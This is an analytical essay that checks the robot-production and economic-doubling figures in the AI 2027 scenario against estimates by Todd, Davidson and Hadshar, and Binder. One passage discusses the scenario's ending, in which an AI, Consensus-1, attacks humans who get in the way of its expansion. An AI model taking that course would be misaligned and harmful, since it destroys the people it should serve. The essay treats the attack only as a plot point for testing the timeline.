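The figure of a million robots a month rests on a short calculation in the February 2028 chapter of the slowdown ending. American plants build about a million cars a month. The AI Futures Project writes that a company that bought and converted a tenth of those plants "might be able to make 100,000 robots per month". OpenBrain begins to do this, and in the next sentence projected output is a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

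The United States builds a little over 10 million cars and light trucks a year, or just under a million a month. AI 2027 rounds this up to a million, a tenth of which is 100,000. It also assumes that a plant can make one robot in the time it took to make one car. It gives no reason for that ratio, though the word "might" suggests the assumption is tentative.

AI 2027 gives no calculation for the last step, from the derived figure of 100,000 robots a month to a million. A footnote defends the speed of the conversion, but the scenario never explains why output should be ten times what a tenth of the car plants would produce. The race ending gives the same million about six months later, without any count of plants.

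### The missing factor of ten

OpenBrain could reach a million robots a month by converting every American car plant, but the country would then stop making cars, and nothing in the story suggests this. Plants abroad are a more plausible source. The world builds roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so converting about 13 per cent of its plants would be enough if they made one robot for each car they used to make. In the story, factories around the world are running day and night by June 2028. But the projection directly follows a passage about American plants, and AI 2027 doesn't mention the purchase of any others at that point.

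The figure may also be explained by *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a post by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander refers readers to Todd's post for the robot calculations. Todd compares robots with cars by weight and concludes that the world's car plants, once converted, could make a billion robots a year, or about 11 for every car. At this ratio, a tenth of the American plants would make slightly more than a million robots a month, the figure in AI 2027.

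This may be where the factor of ten comes from, although the scenario contains no such step. The weights are plausible, since a tenth of American car production, at two tonnes a car, is about 200,000 tonnes a month, enough for a million robots averaging 200 kilograms. A humanoid weighs well under that and a driverless vehicle far more, so the number of robots depends on the mix of machines, which AI 2027 does not specify.

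Comparing robots with cars by weight makes robots look easier to build than they are, because a kilogram of robot contains more motors and joints than a kilogram of car. In the LessWrong discussion of Todd's post, one commenter proposed that a kilogram of humanoid takes about twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, and Todd agreed that he should have included this. The correction lowers the estimated output of the converted plants to about 500,000 robots a month, half the scenario's figure of one million but five times its figure of 100,000.

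Car plants may also suit robot production less well than the ratio implies. They are full of presses, welding lines and paint shops for large metal bodies, and a humanoid needs few of these. It needs small motors, gears and hands, which carmakers mostly don't make. The buyer would get a large building with a strong power connection, a trained workforce and a network of suppliers, but would have to order much of the machinery new. Another commenter in the discussion was more optimistic, pointing out that cars and robots share batteries, motors, chips and sensors, that neither needs a clean room, and that robots can do without the giant casting press that Tesla uses for car bodies.

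A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the current annual count of drones higher, at roughly 16 million. The difficulty is in making capable robots at that rate and starting within a few months.

### Why the authors expect a fast conversion

The historical model is the wartime conversion of car factories, when governments also redirected raw materials and transport. The AI Futures Project imagines the same process under better management. Existing factories first mass-produce robots that superintelligences have designed to be cheaper and better than today's. Those robots help build more efficient factories, which make more advanced robots, and the cycle continues until the robot economy is as large as the human one and needs its own sources of materials and energy.

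Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the conversion would be "about 5x faster" than the wartime one. They call this a reasonable guess that accounts for bottlenecks, but say they are very uncertain. They don't list the bottlenecks or show how much time each would add, so a reader can't tell why they chose five rather than two or ten.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's main argument is that AIs would manage every worker and supplier directly. As evidence of how much management matters, they cite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. In the scenario, almost a million superintelligences are each as far above Musk as he is above an ordinary construction manager. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they take Huang's claim with a "massive grain of salt" and would otherwise project much faster growth.

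Huang's praise for Musk's data centre deserves to be discounted, because his company sold Musk the chips. The data centre is also a weak comparison for a robot factory. Musk's engineers installed it in a disused appliance factory and filled it with chips that Nvidia was already making in large numbers, which showed how quickly a determined buyer can assemble finished equipment. A robot factory in early 2028 would need equipment that somebody must first make, for a product that nobody has yet mass-produced.

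A commenter in the LessWrong discussion reached a similar factor by comparing rocket companies. SpaceX, which Musk runs, seems to move about five times as fast as its competitor Blue Origin, though both face the same physical obstacles. The commenter concluded that bottlenecks hold a well-run company back less than sceptics suppose, and that a superintelligence should be at least as far ahead of Musk as Musk is ahead of his rivals. This is a better argument than the data centre one, because rockets are hard to manufacture. But SpaceX built its lead over many years by developing its own engines and factories, and a new owner of a car plant would have only a few months.

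The same commenter looked briefly at wartime aircraft and thought that production had first risen tenfold in one to two years, then doubled each year. If a superintelligence made this five times faster, a tenfold rise would take roughly two and a half to five months. That would fit the period from February to mid-2028 in the slowdown ending if the plants were already making 100,000 robots a month at the start, but in February OpenBrain is only beginning to buy the plants.

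From this reasoning, the commenter guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. AI 2027 has 12 million robots of all kinds a year at the same point in the race ending, about 80 times fewer. The commenter and AI 2027 both start from the war, raise the speed by a similar factor and cite Musk's record. Since the same reasoning led to such different figures, it can't determine the figure of a million a month, and AI 2027 could have used a much higher or lower number without changing its argument.

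The dates in the slowdown ending also conflict. The footnote justifies the speed of the conversion by saying that almost a million superintelligences are running it, but superintelligence arrives only in April 2028. In February, Safer-3 is doing the work, with 400,000 copies that think at 75 times human speed. Safer-3 is already better than top experts at nearly everything, so it would be an excellent manager. Still, for about half of the build-up, the AI in charge is weaker than the one used to justify the speed.

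Alexander explains why the team models the conversion as sudden. Many sceptics expect AI to improve gradually and automate the economy bit by bit over decades. In AI 2027, software research takes AI to superintelligence within about a year, before it has changed much outside the data centres. The team then asks what such an AI would do with an ordinary human economy. On a gradual path, the AI would start with more robots, because companies would have had years to build them, but the quality of management would not suddenly jump.

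### Willow Run and Alexander's doubts

Alexander's example is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander attributes this to nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's experience in building and staffing factories.

Alexander argues that a superintelligence would have the same advantages. Investors would gladly fund it. Governments would support it because a country that delayed for more than a year or so would fall far behind a rival that didn't, and the superintelligence would be persuasive in any case. Factories would be affordable, since in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. He expects the first robot plants to be existing car factories, probably around Detroit, with human workers. A special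 economic zone might at first cover only a few city blocks around one of them.

Alexander then states the scenario's most important implied step, that if officials in the 1940s could do it in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. He writes twice that he is sceptical of this, though he admits he can object only from "vague heuristics" and credits Kokotajlo and the other forecasters with having done the research.

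Cutting three years to one is a threefold speedup, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of five would cut three years to about seven months. The two figures can be reconciled in the race ending, where production reaches a million a month one year after superintelligence arrives but only about six months after the first special economic zones are created. The slowdown ending is harder to fit, because production is projected to reach that rate four or five months after the zones are announced, which is seven to nine times faster than Willow Run.

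Willow Run is a fair example of what one factory can produce. At a bomber an hour, it made about 700 a month. Each weighed around 16 tonnes empty, so the plant produced roughly 11,000 tonnes of aircraft a month. A million humanoids at 60 kilograms each would weigh 60,000 tonnes, the monthly output of five or six Willow Runs. The United States ran far more than six large weapons plants during the war, so a government that wanted this weight of robots could find the factories and workers.

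Willow Run is less helpful as a guide to how quickly existing factories can be converted, because Ford built it from scratch on farmland. The bomber was also an existing design that had already flown. Much of the early trouble came from finding and housing enough workers and from the army's repeated design changes. A superintelligence could probably avoid many of these problems by teaching unskilled workers on the job and settling the design in simulation. It would have less control over how long toolmakers took to deliver new machines, unless it first sped up the toolmakers.

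This is a firmer basis for Alexander's scepticism than the one he gives. A planner could greatly shorten the parts of the three years spent on confusion, training and redesign, but not the parts spent making heavy equipment to nearly the same degree. If each took half of the three years, and the AI made the first half ten times faster and the second half twice as fast, the total would be about 11 months. With these invented figures, Alexander's one year looks reasonable, but seven months would also require faster toolmaking.

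The basis for the robot figure is hard to check. Alexander says that the scenario's five research supplements turn it "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution", but none of them deals with robotics, so by his standard the robot build-up is closer to story than to research. In its box on the robot economy, AI 2027 links to two general reports on whether AI could cause explosive growth. It also basically agrees with Forethought's account of the industrial explosion, but it doesn't use any of these sources to calculate the figure of a million robots a month.

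### The weight of a car factory

The box also contains the scenario's only calculation of how fast robots and factories could multiply. AI 2027 argues that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself in less than a year too.

AI 2027 estimates the weight of Tesla's Shanghai factory from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, and probably less, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports than a low building. AI 2027 rounds this to "well less than a million tons". The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in about five months on the first estimate, or eight months if it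 weighs a full million tons.

AI 2027 calls this "quick napkin math", and the arithmetic is sound, but a factory that makes its own weight in cars has not made another factory. A bottling plant fills its own weight in drinks within weeks, but it would take a very long time to produce a second bottling plant. The Shanghai factory is similar, because most of a car's weight arrives as steel, aluminium, glass, tyres and battery cells that other companies have made.

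The calculation leaves out the weight of the steel mills, chip plants, battery plants, mines, power stations and specialised machine-tool firms that a robot economy would need to reproduce itself. If the whole chain weighed ten times as much as the car factory, it would take about four years to produce its own weight in cars. Ten is an arbitrary multiple, but any sound estimate would need one, and the time changes in direct proportion to it. Machine tools also take more work per ton than cars, which would slow the process further.

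Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the robot economy to get its raw materials from human mines at first, and superintelligences to have found new deposits by the time it outgrows those mines. Robots might strip-mine the seabed, and new chemical processes might extract more from low-grade ore. They also expect factories to make mining machines and solar panels ahead of demand. This explains how the things omitted from the calculation could be supplied, but the calculation still leaves out their weight.

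Materials would be less of a constraint for the first million robots a month than at larger scales. Todd mentions a suggestion that the batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. At that rate, 12 million a year would need about 12 per cent of current production, or more if many of them were vehicles. That is a large new demand, but a rich buyer could probably meet it by outbidding carmakers. Moving materials may be harder than getting enough of them. A reader of Todd's post objected that the movement of materials is usually the bottleneck and that factories rarely are.

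Ordinary economies suggest a longer doubling time, because they include all of their own mines, mills and power stations. AI 2027 notes that the world economy doubles about every 20 years. Fast-growing countries such as China have sometimes taken less than ten. People consume most of what these economies produce, and new workers take years to grow up. A robot economy could put nearly all its output into new factories and build its own workers, so it should double faster than China did. The scenario's doubling time of about a year lies between the few months suggested by the factory and the decade suggested by China. It is a defensible guess, but the calculation gives no reason to prefer one year to three.

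### Whether the 2030 ending fits the stated growth

In the race ending, the robot economy doubles in about a year, or faster with trade. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the scenario's economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times. At that rate, an economy that had doubled every 20 years would double in about 7.6 months, which is consistent with the scenario's doubling time.

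AI 2027 doesn't compare these rates with what happens in 2030. Starting from a million robots a month at the end of 2028, the factories would make about 46 million more by the middle of 2030 if production doubled every 7.6 months, or about 32 million if it doubled every year. Either total is small for an economy that has filled "large parts of the ocean".

Tesla's Shanghai factory covers about 0.42 square kilometres and makes about 62,500 cars a month. Sixteen factories like it would make a million cars a month on about 7 square kilometres. Robots are smaller than cars, so the same area is a reasonable allowance for a million robots a month. Suppliers, mines and solar panels would need perhaps 100 times as much space as the factories, which would bring the starting area to about 700 square kilometres.

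A million square kilometres, the size of Egypt, is a conservative reading of "large parts of the ocean", since it is less than a third of one per cent of the ocean's area. The table applies four different doubling times to the 14 months from the end of 2028 to the start of March 2030.

| Doubling time | Area from factory floors alone (sq km) | Area with 100 times the space (sq km) |
|---|---|---|
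| One year | 15 | 1,500 |
| 7.6 months | 24 | 2,400 |
| 40 days | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 25 days | 900,000 | 90 million |

At the scenario's growth rate, the robot economy in early 2030 would cover slightly less land than Luxembourg, even with a generous allowance for supporting industry. To fill a million square kilometres by then, it would have to double about every 40 days, or every 25 days if only factory floors are counted. That is 180 to 290 times faster than the present world economy, whereas AI 2027 gives a factor of 32.

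Trade with the human economy doesn't close the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect trade to help most at the beginning, when the robot economy can buy or strip down existing equipment, and less once its needs exceed what people can supply. A million square kilometres is comparable to all the built-up land in the world, and people could not sell the robots enough material to cover it in 14 months.

AI 2027 suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to a few weeks, because plants and insects already manage this and a superintelligent designer would have fewer constraints. It gives the example of an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the whole ocean in two months, with other organisms turning it into useful products for floating factories. The two months are about right, since a single microscopic cell would need around 90 doublings, or about 45 days, to cover the sea.

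Living things show that matter can copy itself within weeks or hours, but they are weaker evidence that an industry could, since a plant doesn't have to make computer chips or electric motors. The word "eventually" is also hard to fit into the scenario's timeline. If growth stayed at one doubling every 7.6 months until the middle of 2029, the robot economy would need to double about every 25 days for the remaining eight months, even with the hundredfold allowance for supporting industry. So the shift to something like the growth of insects has to happen within months of production first reaching a million robots a month. The scenario includes no event that marks this shift, and its summary figure of 1.5 orders of magnitude excludes it.

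The mismatch matters to the plot because Consensus-1 attacks when people get in the way of its expansion. With the hundredfold allowance, the robot economy would reach a million square kilometres around 2035 if it doubled every 7.6 months, and in 2039 if it doubled every year. An AI could still attack in 2030 for some other reason, but lack of room would not be a good one. AI 2027 could fix the ending by moving the attack, describing a much smaller robot economy, or stating that doubling times fall to weeks in 2029. It compares the whole exercise to asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a car factory would make its own weight in cars, so probably none of these dates is meant to be very precise.

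### If superintelligence comes later

The robot dates depend on when superintelligence arrives, and the authors' median forecasts for advanced AI were already later than the story's dates. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note directing readers to a separate page for its latest forecasts, but it left the story's dates unchanged. Using a newer forecast therefore requires moving the robot dates too.

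The simplest way to adjust the scenario's dates for a later superintelligence is to keep the intervals between events the same. In the race ending, robot production reaches a million a month one year after superintelligence arrives, and the attack comes a year and a half later. If superintelligence arrived in December 2029 instead of December 2027, production would reach a million a month at the end of 2030, and the attack would come in the middle of 2032.

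This probably moves the dates too little. The scenario has AI match the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent nine months later. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that if the first milestone came later, they would also expect a longer wait for the second, because slower progress would suggest that the remaining steps are hard too. A two-year delay to the AI programmer would then delay superintelligence, and the robots that follow it, by more than two years. The authors also think that AI progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. If it were five times slower, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2031 and production would reach a million robots a month at the end of 2032.

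If superintelligence arrived later, the year between its arrival and the production of a million robots a month might become shorter. Companies such as Tesla would have several more years to build the robot fleets and factories that OpenBrain's designers rely on. The AI would then have more data and more suppliers already making suitable motors and hands, so it would need to convert fewer factories.

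## Estimates of how fast robots could build more robots

In AI 2027, robot production rises from very little to a million a month within about a year of superintelligence, and an economy run entirely by robots would double in about a year. The published models mostly estimate the doubling time, or how fast robots and factories could multiply once they no longer needed human workers. They deal less with how long it would take to reach that point.

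The most detailed account is Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough note, shared for feedback, and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. It came out on 21 May 2025, the month after AI 2027, so it can't be the source of that scenario's figures. The AI Futures Project cites an earlier Forethought report, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which has a section of about four pages on the same subject.

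### The three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but each robot has to be made in a factory, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI takes to train.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. The workers wear phones or other sensors, and the AI watches them, advises each one in real time and reorganises whole factories. The special economic zones in AI 2027 work similarly. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply a factor of 2 from bringing average workers up to the level of the best, 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2 from moving office workers into manual jobs. This gives 12, which they round to 10.

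The gains for workers and firms come from studies of how much each group varies. In mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The doubling of the workforce is a guess. More importantly, all three factors concern labour. Better operators can't make a metal press that already runs two shifts a day stamp ten times as many parts, and ten times the output needs far more steel and electricity. Top firms also tend to have better machines, which good advice can't supply. The tenfold gain therefore assumes that machines and materials keep up.

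AI 2027 doesn't explain the tenfold difference between 100,000 robots a month and a million a month. A tenfold gain from AI-directed labour could in principle account for the difference, but the scenario doesn't claim such a gain.

The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Robots gradually take over physical tasks until they can do all of them, including making more robots. Some factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the system as a whole reproduces even though no single robot copies itself. Davidson and Hadshar think that many early robots may be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but that later designs will not be limited to that shape.

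The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things are faster to build than large ones, so growth could speed up again. Davidson and Hadshar add that people could choose to stop before any of these stages.

### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time at the start of the robot-factory stage in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and an unlimited supply of cheap AI to control it.

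One estimate compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, which must be an error because American manufacturing is about a thousand times larger, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, manufacturing would take about two years to produce its own value in new equipment.

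This division ignores compounding. If every new machine immediately began making more machines, the stock would double in about 1.4 years. If each took a year to build and install, the doubling time would return to two years, so two years is a reasonable starting figure.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the estimated doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, both of which would lengthen it. But automated factories can run day and night, and superhuman management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on about a year or less.

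The official data therefore support an estimate of two years, and the rest of the speedup is attributed to better management. The management factor comes from the same comparisons of workers and firms as the tenfold gain. Davidson and Hadshar reduce the combined factor of six (two times three) because it seems too aggressive for building factories. The $5.4 trillion also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturing depends on. This omission is less serious than in AI 2027's calculation from the weight of a car factory, because steel mills and chip plants count as manufacturing.

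The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and AI direction might make it twice as productive, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar call this too simple, mainly because of factory costs. Today's price of a robot includes a small share of the cost of a factory that its owner expects to use for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories must too, so the robots a factory makes in one year have to cover the cost of building another, and the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, that cost rises only fivefold, and there is twice as long to recover it through the robot's work.

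The result depends on the share of a robot's price that comes from factory costs, which is not given in the note. If the share is 15 per cent, a robot in an economy that doubles yearly costs $85,000 plus ten times $15,000, or $235,000, and its $240,000 of work just covers this. If the share is 30 per cent, the robot costs $370,000, more than its work is worth, so the economy can't double yearly. With a two-year doubling time, the robot does $480,000 of work, which covers its cost at almost any share.

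Building quickly also adds costs. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require building one in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems fade at a doubling time of around two years, which moves their estimate from five months to between one and two years. They then suppose that half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking, such as engineering and management, which AI would do almost for free. This halves the doubling time to about a year or less. They give the payback estimate less weight than the one from manufacturing data.

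They are right to, because it also values a robot's work at today's wages. An extra worker is worth $40,000 a year in an economy with plenty of machines and few spare people. If hundreds of millions of robots were available, an additional one would be worth much less unless the number of machines for them to operate had also multiplied.

The note's main text puts the first doubling time on the order of a year, while its appendix gives "on the order of a few years". Davidson and Hadshar's historical examples fit the longer figure better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. AI 2027's doubling time of a year or less is compatible with the note's estimates but towards the fast end.

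### Learning curves and the speed of insects

If technology stayed the same, the number of robots would keep doubling at the same pace. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase because manufacturers learn to make things at lower cost as they make more of them. Economists call this relation a learning curve or experience curve. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same factories and robots can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles.

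The speed of this acceleration depends on how many times production must double before the cost halves. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates for other industries: 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips needed only 0.2, which they treat as an outlier. For robots, they cite a figure of 1 from ARK Invest, an investment firm that doesn't provide its raw data. They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

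The difference between one and five is large. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that improvements arrive in steps.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10 years | 30 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 9.8 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |

In the bottom row, the times for a thousandfold and a billionfold increase are almost equal because the last doublings take seconds or less. No physical industry could do this, so growth would have to slow at some point. Until then, even the middle estimates imply far faster growth than a steady doubling time would.

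Learning curves also provide the best support for AI 2027's ending. To fill a million square kilometres by early 2030, the scenario's robot economy would have to double ten or eleven times in about 14 months, which is impossible if every doubling takes 7.6 months. If costs halved with each doubling, the growth would take 15 months, which is close enough for such a rough calculation. If costs halved every three doublings, it would take until mid-2032. The 2030 date therefore requires the most favourable learning rate in Davidson and Hadshar's range, and the AI Futures Project doesn't claim any particular rate.

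Learning curves are less reliable over such large increases. Most of them describe industries that grew over decades while scientists elsewhere also made discoveries, so we can't tell how much of the fall in cost came from production. The economy-wide figure of 3 measures cumulative research spending, and Davidson and Hadshar apply it to robots by assuming that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. They also caution that some other type of equipment might improve more slowly and limit overall growth. If robots became ten times cheaper while power stations didn't, the growth rate would soon depend on power stations.

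To find out how far the acceleration could go, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots the Earth could support. The Earth receives about 200 million gigawatts of sunlight, and a human body runs on 100 watts. Five per cent of the sunlight could therefore power about 100 trillion humanoids as efficient as people. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when the note came out, so the number could grow a billionfold. If the doubling time falls tenfold for every thousandfold increase in numbers, it would eventually reach a few hours. It would reach a few days under their most cautious assumption and less than a second under their most aggressive.

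The starting number of 100,000 probably exaggerates the room for learning. Factories have already made billions of electric motors and batteries, so the makers of these parts have gone through many of the production doublings that the calculation treats as still to come for robots.

Davidson and Hadshar use the doubling times of living things to estimate a limit on how fast robots could multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can go from two to about 200 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats take about six weeks to double. They conclude that doubling times of days or weeks are a reasonable upper bound on the speed of robot growth. Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times in a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

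"Upper bound" is an odd description, because a fly shows that a certain speed of reproduction is possible but doesn't rule out a faster one. Like the plants and insects in AI 2027, it is also weak evidence about how fast an industry could grow. A present-day solar panel needs roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an industry powered by such panels could not double every few weeks. Physics permits doubling that fast, since some small plants double in days on sunlight alone, but solar technology would have to become very different first.

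### Todd's route to a billion robots a year

Benjamin Todd estimates how long it would take to go from a few thousand robots to mass production, which is the question that matters most for AI 2027's headline figure. Alexander refers readers to this estimate.

When Todd wrote, humanoid robots cost about $100,000 each and manufacturers made perhaps 10,000 a year. Solar panels became 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of production. Todd estimates that if robots do the same, a thousandfold increase in production (ten doublings) would bring the price down to about $10,000. A humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, so he thinks the price might eventually reach $1,000, or $2,000 if precise movement remains hard to manufacture.

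Todd's 20 per cent is a sensible middle value, but costs in other industries have fallen by anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent per doubling. After ten doublings, the price would be $60,000 at 5 per cent and $600 at 40 per cent.

A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Todd adds about another 40 cents for maintenance and 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but if that cost falls by two-thirds every year, it will be less than 2 cents after six years. He concludes that a robot would eventually cost under $1 an hour, and that demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year. This assumes that robots can fully replace manual workers, and he expects lower demand while they remain clumsy.

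Todd gets a similar number for supply by assuming the world's car plants are converted to make robots, which he thinks might take under five years. The 90 million cars built each year weigh about 135 million tonnes. If the plants produced half that weight in robots of 80 kilograms each, they could make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion.

Without the car plants, the build-up takes much longer. Tesla more than doubled its car production in many separate years. At one doubling a year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 17 years. Todd's lower bound is growth of 30 per cent a year, which many large companies have sustained. At that rate, it would take 44 years. He guesses that a superintelligence could make the process 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history.

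AI 2027's 12 million robots a year is about ten doublings above Todd's starting point of 10,000. Ten doublings would take ten years at Tesla's pace, or one to five years with Todd's speedup. In the race ending, production reaches this level a year after superintelligence arrives, which needs the full tenfold speedup. In the slowdown ending, it is projected to do so four or five months after the zones are announced, which is too fast even with that speedup. Both timelines look easier to meet if car plants can switch to making robots, since 12 million is about 1 per cent of what Todd thinks they could make. The scenario also counts vehicles and machine tools, and assumes that companies have built large robot fleets by 2027, so it starts from more than 10,000 machines.

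Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious about the start. Citing Todd, they write that making millions of humanoids will take years even after someone develops a perfect one. By the end of 2028 in AI 2027's race ending, factories have probably made about 3 million robots within six months. That figure includes other kinds of robots, while Davidson and Hadshar count only humanoids, but even if a third were humanoids, factories would have made a million of them in half a year. AI 2027's build-up is therefore faster than Davidson and Hadshar expected, though the doubling times are similar.

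### Binder's estimate from industry accounts

In August 2026, Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving published *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, whose calculation includes the mines, mills and power stations that simpler estimates leave out. It uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

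An estimate that leaves out suppliers' equipment makes growth look too fast. Suppose a machine factory needs $50 of equipment for every $100 of machines it makes in a year. The factory alone produces the value of its own equipment in six months. If the steelworks and power plants that supply it need another $100 of equipment, the whole system takes 18 months to produce the value of all its equipment, three times as long.

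The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. In the standard notation, the calculation looks for a growth rate *g* that satisfies

*x = Ax + gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's output, *A* records the goods that industries use up in production (including replacements for worn-out equipment), and *B* records the equipment and buildings they need for each unit of output. Total output must cover the goods used up and the new equipment for growth, with nothing left over for human consumption.

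Binder applies this to 402 industries in the 2017 tables, the latest available, with robots and computer chips replacing workers. He finds that output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes the time it takes to build things. Tables for other advanced economies give similar results. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the growth rate, since they are a small part of total output. So the exact price of a humanoid, which Todd spends much of his post on, matters little for the doubling time.

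An automated economy could grow this fast because it can reinvest what people now consume. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment. Binder finds that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output and gave people the rest. That is about 52 per cent growth a year, close to the 50 per cent Alexander gives in Astral Codex Ten for an economy fully automated by superintelligence.

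Binder's analysis is better evidence for a doubling time of about a year than the AI Futures Project had when it wrote the scenario. It uses far more detailed data than Davidson and Hadshar, though it isn't wholly independent of their work, since they thank Binder for suggesting their comparison of output with capital. Binder assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, without superintelligence or new inventions, and thinks that better production methods would make growth faster still.

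Binder's account of the early years is less favourable to AI 2027. He models what would happen if such an AI arrived today, using a simpler, 71-sector version of the tables. Investors rush to buy machinery and hire construction workers, so the prices of physical goods rise at first. Factories might take on more people during the boom. Total output takes several years to double because robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

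In AI 2027, robot production takes one year to reach 12 million a year, perhaps two or three times as fast as Binder's build-up. Superintelligent management might account for the difference. Powering the robots wouldn't be an obstacle. At Todd's figure of 300 watts each, 12 million robots would use 3.6 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of average American electricity generation, though the factories and data centres supporting them would need more.

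### Supply chains, materials and know-how

The reader of Todd's post who sees moving materials as the usual bottleneck wrote that large car factories depend on suppliers that can fill a whole region. A storm or a missing memory chip can shut the plant. In 2021, a shortage of chips that made up a small part of each car's cost kept carmakers from building millions of cars. Binder includes suppliers in his calculation, but his 402 industries are still broad categories, so the average for an industry hides a shortage of one type of gear or sensor. His estimate of yearly doubling assumes that all the industries can expand together.

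The reader also argued that robots are much harder to make than cars, because a machine with 240 ways of moving needs precise joints and careful calibration. Workers still build such machines by hand, the reader said, and moving them from laboratory to factory would take 20 years. However, 240 is close to the figure for a human body, and current humanoids manage with a few dozen. Binder points out that people do farm work and weld with prosthetic hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He argues that simple grippers could do a lot with a good enough AI in control. A commenter in *Once robots can do physical jobs*, the LessWrong discussion of Todd's post, mentions a remotely controlled robot that can cook and fold laundry, which students built from about $30,000 of parts. This counters the claim that useful robots need human-like bodies, but a single robot built by students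 is weak evidence about making a million a month.

Another objection is that robots need raw materials, whose prices would rise as demand grew. A commenter in the same discussion singles out neodymium, a rare-earth metal used in motors, because data centres already strain the supply. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, since people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or improved their mines. They add that the human body consists of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so capable machines don't inherently require rare ones.

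The historical reply is less convincing at these speeds. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year has more than two decades to double its supply of a metal, and new mines often take ten years or more to open. An economy that doubles every year has only one year, which is too short unless AI makes mining much faster. Binder argues instead that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. This holds if spending more yields more metal, but not if the metal hasn't been mined yet. However, he expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would then push the doubling time closer to two years.

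Repairs could slow the build-up too. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* objected that Todd had left out the cost of servicing the robots. Todd replied that he had assumed they would need little, and guessed that a year's maintenance on a car costs under 10 per cent of its price. The commenter answered that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need 22 times the usual maintenance, or about 220 per cent of its price each year. Todd conceded that his hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two. At the commenter's rate, a $10,000 robot would cost about $3 an hour, which is more than seven times the 40 cents Todd gives for the hardware alone but still much less than a worker in a rich country costs.

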